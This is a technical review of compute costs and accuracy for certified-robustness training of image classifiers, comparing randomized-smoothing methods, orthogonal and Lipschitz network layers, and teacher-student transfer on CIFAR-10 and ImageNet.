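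Ranking the methods by number of epochs would give a different order. SmoothMix took 456 seconds per epoch and 18.98 hours in total, which works out to 150 epochs. Liu and colleagues also trained SmoothAdv for 150 epochs, yet its slowdown is nine times as large as SmoothMix's. MACER needs almost three times as many epochs as SmoothAdv but had less than half its slowdown.

The number of passes per image explains the running times much better. The table shows the CIFAR-10 settings and times that Liu and colleagues report for one V100 card. Each pass runs one noisy copy forward and backward through the network. The pass counts follow from the formula above.

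| Method | Epochs | Attack steps | Noisy copies | Passes per image per epoch | Passes per image in all | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 or 0.5 | 150 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 3,600 | 15.5 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 1 | 150 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 1,800 | 8.0 |
| MACER, all σ | 440 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 7,040 | 32.8 |

A thousand passes per image took 4.3 to 4.7 hours in every row. Halving the number of noisy copies saves as much time as halving the number of epochs.

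SmoothAdv took more than twice as long as MACER in the measurements of Vaishnavi and colleagues, but a quarter to a half as long in those of Liu and colleagues. A stronger attack in the first set of measurements would explain the difference. With ten attack steps on eight copies of each image, SmoothAdv needs 88 passes per image per epoch, or 13,200 over 150 epochs, which is nearly twice MACER's total. A slowdown figure for SmoothAdv therefore means little without the number of attack steps and copies.

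Liu and colleagues also state that AdvMacer, which takes as long as SmoothAdv, is 2.5 times faster than consistency regularisation. This is hard to reconcile with the pass counts, because consistency regularisation uses two copies and no attack, so it would have to run for more than 2,000 epochs to take that long.

SmoothAdv can also work with very few passes. On ImageNet, the best configuration that Liu and colleagues found in earlier work used one attack step and one noisy copy, or two passes per image. Its 90 epochs took 48 hours, compared with 70 hours for MACER, and its ACR was higher at every noise level (for example, 0.801 versus 0.628 at σ = 0.5).

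### AdvMacer and the comparison by training hours

AdvMacer applies MACER's loss to the attacked image that SmoothAdv finds. SmoothAdv trains the network to classify that image correctly, and AdvMacer also trains it to have a large certified radius there. The radius comes from probabilities that SmoothAdv has already computed, so the extra term adds almost no time.

To compare training speeds, Liu and colleagues trained AdvMacer and MACER on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and measured ACR every 25 epochs. They plotted the best ACR so far against training time. For the same training time, AdvMacer's best ACR was up to 124% higher than MACER's.

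That figure exaggerates AdvMacer's advantage because the plot compares a finished run with the first quarter of another, and checkpoints from long runs are generally misleading in this way. AdvMacer finishes its 150 epochs in 8 hours, by which time MACER has reached only about epoch 107 of a planned 440. Nobody has published a MACER run with a schedule designed for 8 hours.

The gain is smaller but still useful over complete training runs. AdvMacer reached an ACR of 0.794 in 8 hours, which is 3.4% higher than the 0.768 MACER reached in 32.8 hours. (The paper's text gives the gain as 7%, but that calculation uses the ACRs for σ = 0.25.) AdvMacer's clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than MACER's at σ = 1, but 3.4 points lower at σ = 0.25 and 5.0 points lower at σ = 0.5.

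AdvMacer takes as long to train as SmoothAdv but performs slightly better. It raised ACR by 0.013, 0.007 and 0.036 at the three noise levels, and clean accuracy by about 2 points at each.

Averaging the outputs of several networks raises the ACR a little further. At σ = 1, three AdvMacer networks together had an ACR of 0.805, 0.011 higher than a single network, but they required three times the training.

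### A pretrained denoiser before an existing classifier

An existing accurate classifier may not need training on noisy inputs. Denoised smoothing removes the noise from each noisy copy and then passes the result to the classifier. The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier combined.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues strengthened this approach in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise over many steps, and denoised smoothing uses only one of these steps. Sun and colleagues tested such a system without further training, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

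On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, it had 74.4% clean accuracy and certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% and 37% of images at those radii, using plain noise training and the best σ for each radius.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the results depend more on the radius. The denoised system had 86.6% clean accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the SmoothMix network of Vaishnavi and colleagues. At radius 0.5 the two were almost equal, at 57.0% and 57.4%. At radius 0.75, SmoothMix was ahead, 46.3% to 35.3%. Part of that gap may be due to certification, because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.80 at this noise level.

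This approach moves computation to pretraining and test time. It requires a diffusion model and a classifier that have already been trained on suitable images. These have 50 million and 87 million parameters respectively for CIFAR-10, and 552 million and 305 million for ImageNet. Certification then runs every noisy copy through both models. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 4090, about as long as Cohen and colleagues needed for ten times as many copies on an older card.

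### A separate noise level for each image

A single σ has to suit every image, although some images remain recognisable under much heavier noise than others. Dual Randomized Smoothing uses a second network, the noise estimator, to choose σ for each image from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The classifier then votes on copies of the image with that amount of noise added.

An attacker might change the choice of σ as well as the vote. Sun and colleagues therefore smooth the estimator too, which gives a radius within which its choice cannot change. Within the smaller of the two radii, both the noise level and the predicted class stay the same. They proved this and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, but allowing for this reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 in one example.

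Training the estimator takes three steps.

1. For every training image, estimate the certified radius at each candidate σ from 100 noisy copies.
2. Turn the radii into soft labels by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 become labels of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. The estimator therefore loses little by choosing wrongly when the choice hardly matters.
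3. Train on these labels with consistency regularisation, for 90 epochs on CIFAR-10 or nine on ImageNet.

The first step takes the most time. On CIFAR-10, it took 6.0 GPU-hours on an RTX 4090, and training the estimator took 2.5. On ImageNet, the first step ran on 128 GPUs for 42.2 hours, or about 5,400 GPU-hours, and training took about 500 more.

Labelling fewer images avoids most of this computation. Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 estimators on random samples of 60% and 20% of the training images, and certified accuracy hardly changed. The 20% sample reduces labelling to about 1.2 GPU-hours, and 90 passes over it process as many images as 18 full epochs. Estimating the radii from 1,000 or 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 brought almost no benefit. If a 20% sample worked equally well on ImageNet, labelling would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, but Sun and colleagues tested smaller samples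 only on CIFAR-10.

The last stage fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images with the noise levels that the estimator chooses. This took 15 epochs and one GPU-hour on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a single pass over 2% of the training images was enough and took 5.6 GPU-hours. It raised clean accuracy from 67.8% to 74.0% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 40.4% to 48.0%. Sun and colleagues did not retrain the ImageNet estimator afterwards, so this improvement is due to fine-tuning alone.

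The table compares the dual system on CIFAR-10 with denoised smoothing at a fixed σ. The fixed-σ systems have no fine-tuning.

| System | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 4.89% |
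| Dual, before fine-tuning | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 12.73% | 4.73% | 3.54% |
| Dual, after fine-tuning | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% |

The dual system is useful when one classifier has to cover a wide range of radii. It beats Multiscale, the leading earlier method with variable noise, at most radii, for example by 45.27% to 39.15% at radius 0.5. For a single target radius up to 1.25, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 gives higher clean and certified accuracy with no training. Training the full dual system took 19.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, and certification takes 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

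### Laplace-bridged smoothing and the limits of its certificate

Lin and colleagues propose a Laplace-bridged method to avoid noise training and most of the sampling. It treats the network as linear around the input, so that Gaussian noise in the image produces Gaussian noise in the class scores, and the network never processes a noisy image. The method then approximates the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It samples from that distribution to estimate pA and puts a lower bound on pA into the usual radius formula.

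Lin and colleagues report far better results than those of ordinary smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, they report certified accuracies of 85.4% at radius 0 and 81.1% at radius 0.5, with certification taking 0.7 seconds per image. The corresponding figures on ImageNet are 67.0%, 58.2% and 10.8 seconds.

These figures can't be certificates for the smoothed network. When Lin and colleagues used ordinary sampling to certify CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4%. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, sampling would have confirmed almost every image on which the correct class really wins more than half the vote. The 85.4% therefore describes the linear approximation, which is very inaccurate for noise with a length of about 28. The paper's theorem bounds the error of the Dirichlet step but not that of the linear approximation.

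The proof also does not cover using the linear approximation itself as the classifier. The smoothing theorem compares the votes of one fixed classifier at two nearby inputs, but this method builds a different linear approximation at each input. Anyone who needs a proof should therefore still train the base classifier on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it.

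## Training Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network can certify a prediction in one forward pass, but training it takes a lot of compute. Every training step has to control how much each layer can stretch its input, and recent networks train for 400 to 800 epochs. The radii below are in the ℓ2 norm, except in the last part, which covers ℓ∞.

### Why the layers are orthogonal

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the product of its layers' constants, is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and using the bound makes the certified radius four times too small.

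Orthogonal layers avoid this mismatch. An orthogonal matrix W preserves the length of every vector (‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖), so it stretches no direction more than another, and a chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Gradients also keep their length during backpropagation. ReLU would not preserve these lengths because it sets negative values to zero, so most Lipschitz networks use MaxMin, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller.

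Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal than dense layers because their filters overlap, and orthogonalising the filter weights directly does not work. One solution is to use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution over an s × s image with c channels into s² separate multiplications by c × c matrices, provided the image wraps around at its edges. If each of those matrices is orthogonal, so is the convolution.

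### What each layer type computes

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) examines seven ways to build a convolution with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the table, A is a skew-symmetric matrix (its transpose is −A) and σ is an activation function.

| Layer | How it limits the constant | Main extra work per training step |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Builds the kernel from several orthogonal matrices | Repeated orthogonalisation, many matrix products |
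| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ at each frequency | Fourier transforms, matrix inverses |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) at each frequency | Fourier transforms, ten rounds of Newton's method |
| SOC | Exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution | Five convolutions instead of one |
| AOL | Rescales the weights | Convolution of the kernel with itself |
| CPL | x − 2Wᵀσ(Wx + b)/‖W‖² | A second convolution, power iteration |
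| SLL | CPL with AOL's rescaling | A second convolution, the rescaling |

Power iteration finds ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any vector. It multiplies a random vector by W and Wᵀ in turn, rescaling it each time, until the vector settles in the direction that W stretches most. Each training step changes W only slightly, so training code can store the vector and do just one iteration per step.

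The Fourier methods need much more memory because they store a matrix for every frequency. With 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 convolution has 36,864 weights. According to the formulas of Prach and colleagues, Cayley stores about 6 million intermediate numbers to transform those weights, and LOT stores about 168 million. Reducing the batch size does not help, since this memory does not depend on the number of images. The largest LOT network did not fit on an 80 GB graphics card.

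### Seven layers with equal training time

Prach and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz layers using the same architecture, loss and optimiser, and fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs. They did a complete run for each time budget, with its own learning-rate schedule, so the results show what a short run can achieve. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks of about 25 million parameters on one A100. The epoch counts and the shorter runs come from their *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024). Certified accuracy is at radius 36/255, or 0.141.

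| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | Certified, 2 hours | Certified, 10 hours | Certified, 24 hours | Clean, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 522 | 61.6% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 76.6% |
| AOL | 367 | 57.0% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 73.4% |
| SLL | 353 | 57.4% | 61.5% | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| SOC | 201 | 60.3% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 57.9% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Cayley | 70 | 55.8% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 74.4% |
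| LOT | 11 | 45.7% | 54.7% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

An epoch took about 14 seconds with CPL and 11 minutes with LOT. Two hours is enough to reach 60% certified accuracy with either CPL or SOC. Reaching 65% takes ten hours (about 1,000 epochs) with SOC and 24 hours (about 6,300 epochs) with CPL. In several of these cases the certified accuracy is close to the target, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

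The number of epochs explains little of the ranking. AOL completed almost twice as many epochs as SOC and did worse at every budget. Prach and colleagues think the main factor is how easily a layer can represent the identity map, which passes its input on unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can represent it, whereas BCOP and Cayley neither represent it easily nor start close to it.

All the layers gained much more between two and ten hours than between ten and 24 hours. LOT gained the most after ten hours, 4.0 points, having completed only about 55 epochs by then. Prach and colleagues report that the training loss falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs, which usually makes training to convergence impossible.

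Larger networks are not always better under a time limit, because they complete fewer epochs. A LOT network with a quarter of the parameters of the one in the table reached 64.6% certified accuracy in 24 hours, six points higher. Shortening the epochs with 1 × 1 filters usually didn't help either. In a small network, it lowered SOC's certified accuracy from 62.9% to 54.2%.

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for most purposes, and SOC when time and memory are plentiful. On Imagenette, which has larger images, CPL was clearly best, with 82.4% certified accuracy compared with 78.4% for SOC. However, CPL is sensitive to its initial weights, and some long runs failed with numerical errors.

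### LiResNet and the EMMA loss

Unlike these layers, GloRo training leaves the weights unconstrained. It estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and includes the result in the loss. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) made this work in deeper networks by changing the residual block.

An ordinary residual block outputs x + g(x), where g contains several layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if the worst-case changes in x and g(x) point in the same direction. LiResNet makes g a single convolution and puts the activations between blocks. Each block is then equivalent to one convolution, so power iteration can estimate its constant directly. When Hu, Zou and colleagues increased the depth from 6 blocks to 18 on CIFAR-10, LiResNet's certified accuracy at radius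 36/255 rose from 65.5% to 66.6%. An ordinary residual network stayed near 60%, and a plain convolutional network failed to train at 18 blocks.

Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), handles all the wrong classes at once. Let f_y be the score of the correct class, fᵢ that of another class, and Kᵢ the Lipschitz constant of the difference between them. The radius already certified against class i is

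κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ)/Kᵢ.

EMMA limits κᵢ to between 0 and a target radius ε, calls the result ε̃ᵢ, and adds ε̃ᵢKᵢ to the wrong class's score:

loss = −ln[exp(f_y) / Σ exp(fᵢ + ε̃ᵢKᵢ)].

The sum includes the correct class, for which ε̃ is 0.

Suppose the correct class scores 2, two other classes score 1.5 and 0.5, both constants are 1 and ε is 1. The certified radii are 0.5 and 1.5, so EMMA uses 0.5 and 1. The adjusted scores are 2, 2 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.96. Ordinary cross-entropy would give 0.60, and using the full ε for both classes would give 1.18. The optimiser treats ε̃ᵢ as fixed within each step. Otherwise the adjusted score of the closer class would equal f_y by definition, and that class would contribute nothing to the gradient.

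For a misclassified image, κᵢ is negative for at least one class, and EMMA reduces to the ordinary loss for that class. The training radius then grows with the image's margin. EMMA adjusts this radius for each image and class, whereas the ramp in interval training raises it for all images together.

The earlier GloRo loss pushed away only the closest wrong class, which often changed from one epoch to the next. During the first 100 epochs, that class changed for more than 30% of TinyImageNet images per epoch, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. The EMMA loss also helped more on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It raised LiResNet's certified accuracy over TRADES, the better of the earlier losses, by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on TinyImageNet.

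### BRONet and the logit annealing loss

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, returned to exactly orthogonal layers but made them less expensive. Their BRO layer uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has m rows and n columns and n is smaller than m. With V = (1, 1)ᵀ, for example, VᵀV is 2, and W swaps the two coordinates and reverses their signs. The matrix to invert is only n × n, and the result is exact, so no iterative approximation is needed. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula at each Fourier frequency.

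The value of n affects the time per epoch. For one CIFAR-100 network, an epoch took 2.82 minutes with n = m/2, 1.92 with m/4 and 1.57 with m/8. In the same order, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 39.7%, 40.2% and 40.2%, and clean accuracy was 54.1%, 54.0% and 52.8%. Reducing n from m/2 to m/4 therefore cuts the time by about a third with almost no loss of accuracy, which would save 12 hours over 800 epochs.

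In a separate comparison, Lai and colleagues trained the same ten-layer design for 200 epochs with BRO, LOT and SOC layers. At the largest width, LOT took 4.7 times as long per epoch as BRO. SOC trained about 18% faster than BRO but was almost eight times slower at inference. BRO certified 36.7% of CIFAR-100 images, LOT 36.1% and SOC 35.5%.

The logit annealing loss addresses a different problem. A network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot give every image a large margin. An earlier loss rewarded larger margins without limit, which let easy images dominate the gradient. Logit annealing reduces the loss of images that already have a good margin:

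loss = −T(1 − p)^β ln p.

Here p is the softmax probability of the correct class, computed after subtracting an offset ξ from that class's score and dividing all the scores by a temperature T. Lai and colleagues use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

With two classes, the loss is 1.47 at a margin of 0, 0.36 at a margin of 1 and 0.016 at a margin of 2. Without the factor (1 − p)^β, the losses would be 2.05, 1.18 and 0.52. The optimiser could then still reduce the loss considerably by enlarging the margin of an image that already has a margin of 2, even though an image with a margin of 0 is on the decision boundary.

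Replacing cross-entropy with this loss in a small network raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 1.8 points on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.4 points on TinyImageNet. Annealing strength matters mainly at larger radii. Raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy by only about 0.2 points at 36/255, but lowered it from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255.

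BRONet combines BRO layers with this loss and an EMMA term for its first, unconstrained layers. Training takes 800 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 400 on ImageNet. The learning rate rises for 20 epochs and then falls along a cosine curve. EMMA's target radius is 108/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 72/255 on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the larger BRONet reached 81.6% clean and 70.6% certified accuracy, compared with 81.0% and 69.8% for a LiResNet that Lai and colleagues trained for the same 800 epochs. The gains were larger on ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 47.3% to 49.3% and certified accuracy from 35.3% to 37.6%. Of the 2.3-point gain in certified accuracy, 1.3 points came from the new loss, 0.5 from a change to the pooling layer and 0.5 from the BRO layers. Lai and colleagues did not test shorter schedules for BRONet, so it is unknown whether it needs all 800 epochs.

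### LipNeXt: updating the orthogonal matrices directly

All the orthogonal layers so far store unconstrained weights and convert them into an orthogonal matrix at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrix X itself and rotate it:

new X = X · exp(Δ).

The matrix Δ is a small skew-symmetric update computed from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal.

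Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow. Since the learning rate is around 0.001, Δ is usually small, and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson use I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05. They add the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the quartic term for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential only for norms above 1.

For a two-dimensional rotation of 0.03 radians, the three-term series lengthens vectors by a factor of only about 1.0000001. With batches of 256, a CIFAR-10 epoch has about 195 updates, so the error after one epoch would be about 0.002%. Stopping at I + Δ would lengthen the vectors by about 9% over the epoch.

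Small errors still build up over hundreds of epochs, so at the end of each epoch Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replace X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. They also adapt Lookahead, which periodically moves the weights halfway back towards an earlier point. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would not give an orthogonal one, so they return to the earlier matrix and apply half of the accumulated updates. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch, and to 72.4% without Lookahead.

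LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a filter acting on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. Certified accuracy was 53.6% with no shifts and 67.4% with every channel shifted.

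At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt has only slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius, 36/255, but its advantage grows to two points at 72/255. With 64 million parameters, it reached 81.5% clean accuracy and 71.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% and 73.2%.

### Minutes per epoch on ImageNet

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compared training speeds on a machine with eight H100 cards. They trained the largest LipNeXt on two such machines and converted its training time to the equivalent on one machine. LipNeXt has separate networks for the two radii.

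| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Clean / certified, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

For the LiResNet with these results at 36/255, Hu, Zou and colleagues give a size of 86 million parameters, not 51 million.

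A LipNeXt with a billion parameters trains faster per epoch than a BRONet less than a tenth of its size, partly because LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, for which current software has no efficient low-precision format. LiResNet sometimes overflows with 16-bit numbers, so it needs 32-bit ones.

BRONet's 400 epochs take about 70 hours at this speed, or 560 GPU-hours. The same number of epochs would take 475 GPU-hours with the smaller LipNeXt and 950 with the larger one. The larger LipNeXt has twice as many parameters and takes twice as long to train, and its certified accuracy is about one point higher.

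At radius 1, randomized smoothing still certifies a much larger share of images than Lipschitz networks do. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images with plain noise training, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. But certification is much faster with a Lipschitz network. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with LiResNet in less than a minute.

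### Adding generated images

Training on images from a diffusion model has improved Lipschitz networks more than most changes to the layers or the loss. The diffusion model learns only from the original training set, so this adds no real images. Lai and colleagues used 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255.

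| Network and dataset | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% / 70.6% | 87.2% / 78.3% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 54.3% / 40.2% | 61.6% / 49.1% |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 49.3% / 37.6% | 52.3% / 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (256 million), CIFAR-10 | 85.0% / 73.2% | 88.2% / 79.2% |
| LipNeXt (256 million), CIFAR-100 | 57.4% / 44.1% | 62.1% / 51.2% |

Trained with generated images, the 86-million-parameter BRONet has slightly higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than the billion-parameter LipNeXt trained without them, but its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower.

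Generated images also help small networks. Altstidl and colleagues used them to train a LOT network with 5 million parameters in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. Prach and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 81.4% clean and 69.1% certified. An earlier LOT network with 27 million parameters, trained without generated images, had reached 76.8% and 64.4%.

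The epoch count doesn't reflect the extra computation from generated images. On the CIFAR datasets, Lai and colleagues add 768 generated images to every batch of 256 real ones. If an epoch still means one pass over the real images, it processes four times as many images as it would without the generated ones, so an 800-epoch run takes as much computation as 3,200 ordinary epochs. On CIFAR-10, training uses each real image 800 times and each generated one about 30 times.

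Lai and colleagues report no run that processes as many images without the generated ones, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Lipschitz networks have tended to underfit, so they could benefit from more updates as well as from new images. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) describes fitting the training data as a bigger challenge than generalising to new images. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports more underfitting than overfitting in the leading methods.

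Very large networks do overfit. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged LipNeXt further on the real CIFAR images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. With generated images, both accuracies rose. On CIFAR-10, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7%. Generated data is therefore most clearly necessary when the network is large and the dataset is small.

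### Networks built for the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ perturbations, but inefficiently. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 is a perturbation of ℓ2 size about 111/255. BRONet certifies 42.5% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, so its certificates cover slightly fewer at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, where MTL-IBP certifies over 64%.

ℓ∞-distance networks, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced in 2021, control the ℓ∞ norm directly. Each neuron measures how far its input x is from its weights w:

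output = max |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b, where the maximum runs over all coordinates j.

If no input coordinate changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most δ, so the network has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 without orthogonalisation. Brau and colleagues' general formula then gives a certified radius of half the margin between the top two scores, since a perturbation could lower the top score and raise the second, each by the perturbation's full size.

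These neurons are difficult to train because only the coordinate with the largest difference receives a gradient. Training therefore begins with the ℓp norm, (Σ|xⱼ − wⱼ|^p)^(1/p), at a moderate p, and gradually raises p until the norm becomes ℓ∞. For differences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the gradients have sizes of about 0.87, 0.18 and 0.00001 at p = 8, compared with 1, 0 and 0 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The guarantee is weak while p is small. A neuron with n inputs has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of up to n^(1/p). For 3,072 inputs, this bound is 2.7 at p = 8 and 1.008 at p = 1,000. The bounds multiply across layers, so the network needs enough epochs at a high p to adapt to the final norm.

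This may explain why the ℓ∞-distance network's verified error at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.90% to 68.44% when Shi and colleagues cut training from 800 epochs to 160. Their improved IBP reached 65.58% after 160 epochs, which is slightly worse than the ℓ∞-distance network after 800 epochs but almost three points better than the same network after 160.

SortNet (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) generalises these neurons. It sorts the values |xⱼ + bⱼ| from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron without its bias term. Spreading the weight lets several coordinates affect the output while keeping the Lipschitz constant at most 1.

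Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so training instead applies dropout to the values and takes the maximum of those that remain. This works because, if each value is dropped with probability ρ, the expected maximum is a weighted sum of the sorted values, with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet reached about 55% clean accuracy and 40% certified accuracy, the latter roughly five points higher than the best interval-trained networks.

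## Training from a robust teacher

In randomized smoothing, learning from a robust teacher network makes each of a student network's epochs several times faster. In interval-based training, it lengthens training slightly but improves the finished network. Neither use has so far reduced the number of epochs a student needs.

### Certified Robustness Transfer

Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT), which Vaishnavi and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains only the teacher with a slow method such as SmoothMix. The student learns by copying the teacher's outputs on noisy images.

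1. Add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each image in a batch.
2. Run the noisy images through both networks, which gives two vectors of class probabilities per image.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two vectors and average it over the batch.
4. Update the student's weights to reduce this average, leaving the teacher unchanged.

If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.255. The loss does not use the labels. The only computation added to plain noise training is the teacher's forward pass.

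The certified radius grows with the probability of the correct class under noise. Let t and s be the average probabilities that the teacher and the student give this class. Since t cannot be negative, Vaishnavi and colleagues derive the bound

s ≥ −(t − s),

so reducing the gap t − s raises a lower limit on s. This is a weak guarantee, because when the two networks agree exactly it only says that s is at least 0. It is more informative to keep t and write s = t − (t − s). If t is 0.9 and the gap is at most 0.05, s is at least 0.85. At σ = 0.25, if the votes follow these averages, the student's radius is at least 0.26, compared with 0.32 for the teacher. The correct class must also be the most probable one, which is why the student copies the whole vector.

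### Shorter epochs, but more of them

Vaishnavi and colleagues used SmoothMix to train a ResNet110 teacher on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, then used Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT) to transfer its robustness to three newer architectures. The training hours for CRT don't include the time spent training the teacher.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | ACR | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
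| ResNeXt29 | Plain noise training | 79.71% | 48.67% | 0.474 | 4.55 |
| ResNeXt29 | SmoothMix | 75.98% | 53.78% | 0.516 | 45.21 |
| ResNeXt29 | CRT | 77.57% | 58.31% | 0.558 | 4.80 |
| DLA | Plain noise training | 81.30% | 54.48% | 0.521 | 3.08 |
| DLA | SmoothMix | 77.72% | 57.69% | 0.551 | 35.60 |
| DLA | CRT | 77.31% | 58.26% | 0.554 | 3.46 |
| RegNetX | Plain noise training | 80.53% | 50.32% | 0.487 | 3.05 |
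| RegNetX | SmoothMix | 76.48% | 56.36% | 0.538 | 15.39 |
| RegNetX | CRT | 77.89% | 59.36% | 0.564 | 3.44 |

CRT trained on average 8.06 times as fast as SmoothMix, even though it ran for 200 epochs and SmoothMix for 150. The speedup came entirely from shorter epochs, since a SmoothMix epoch took on average 10.75 times as long as a CRT epoch. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 students only for 200 epochs, so it is unknown whether a student could stop earlier.

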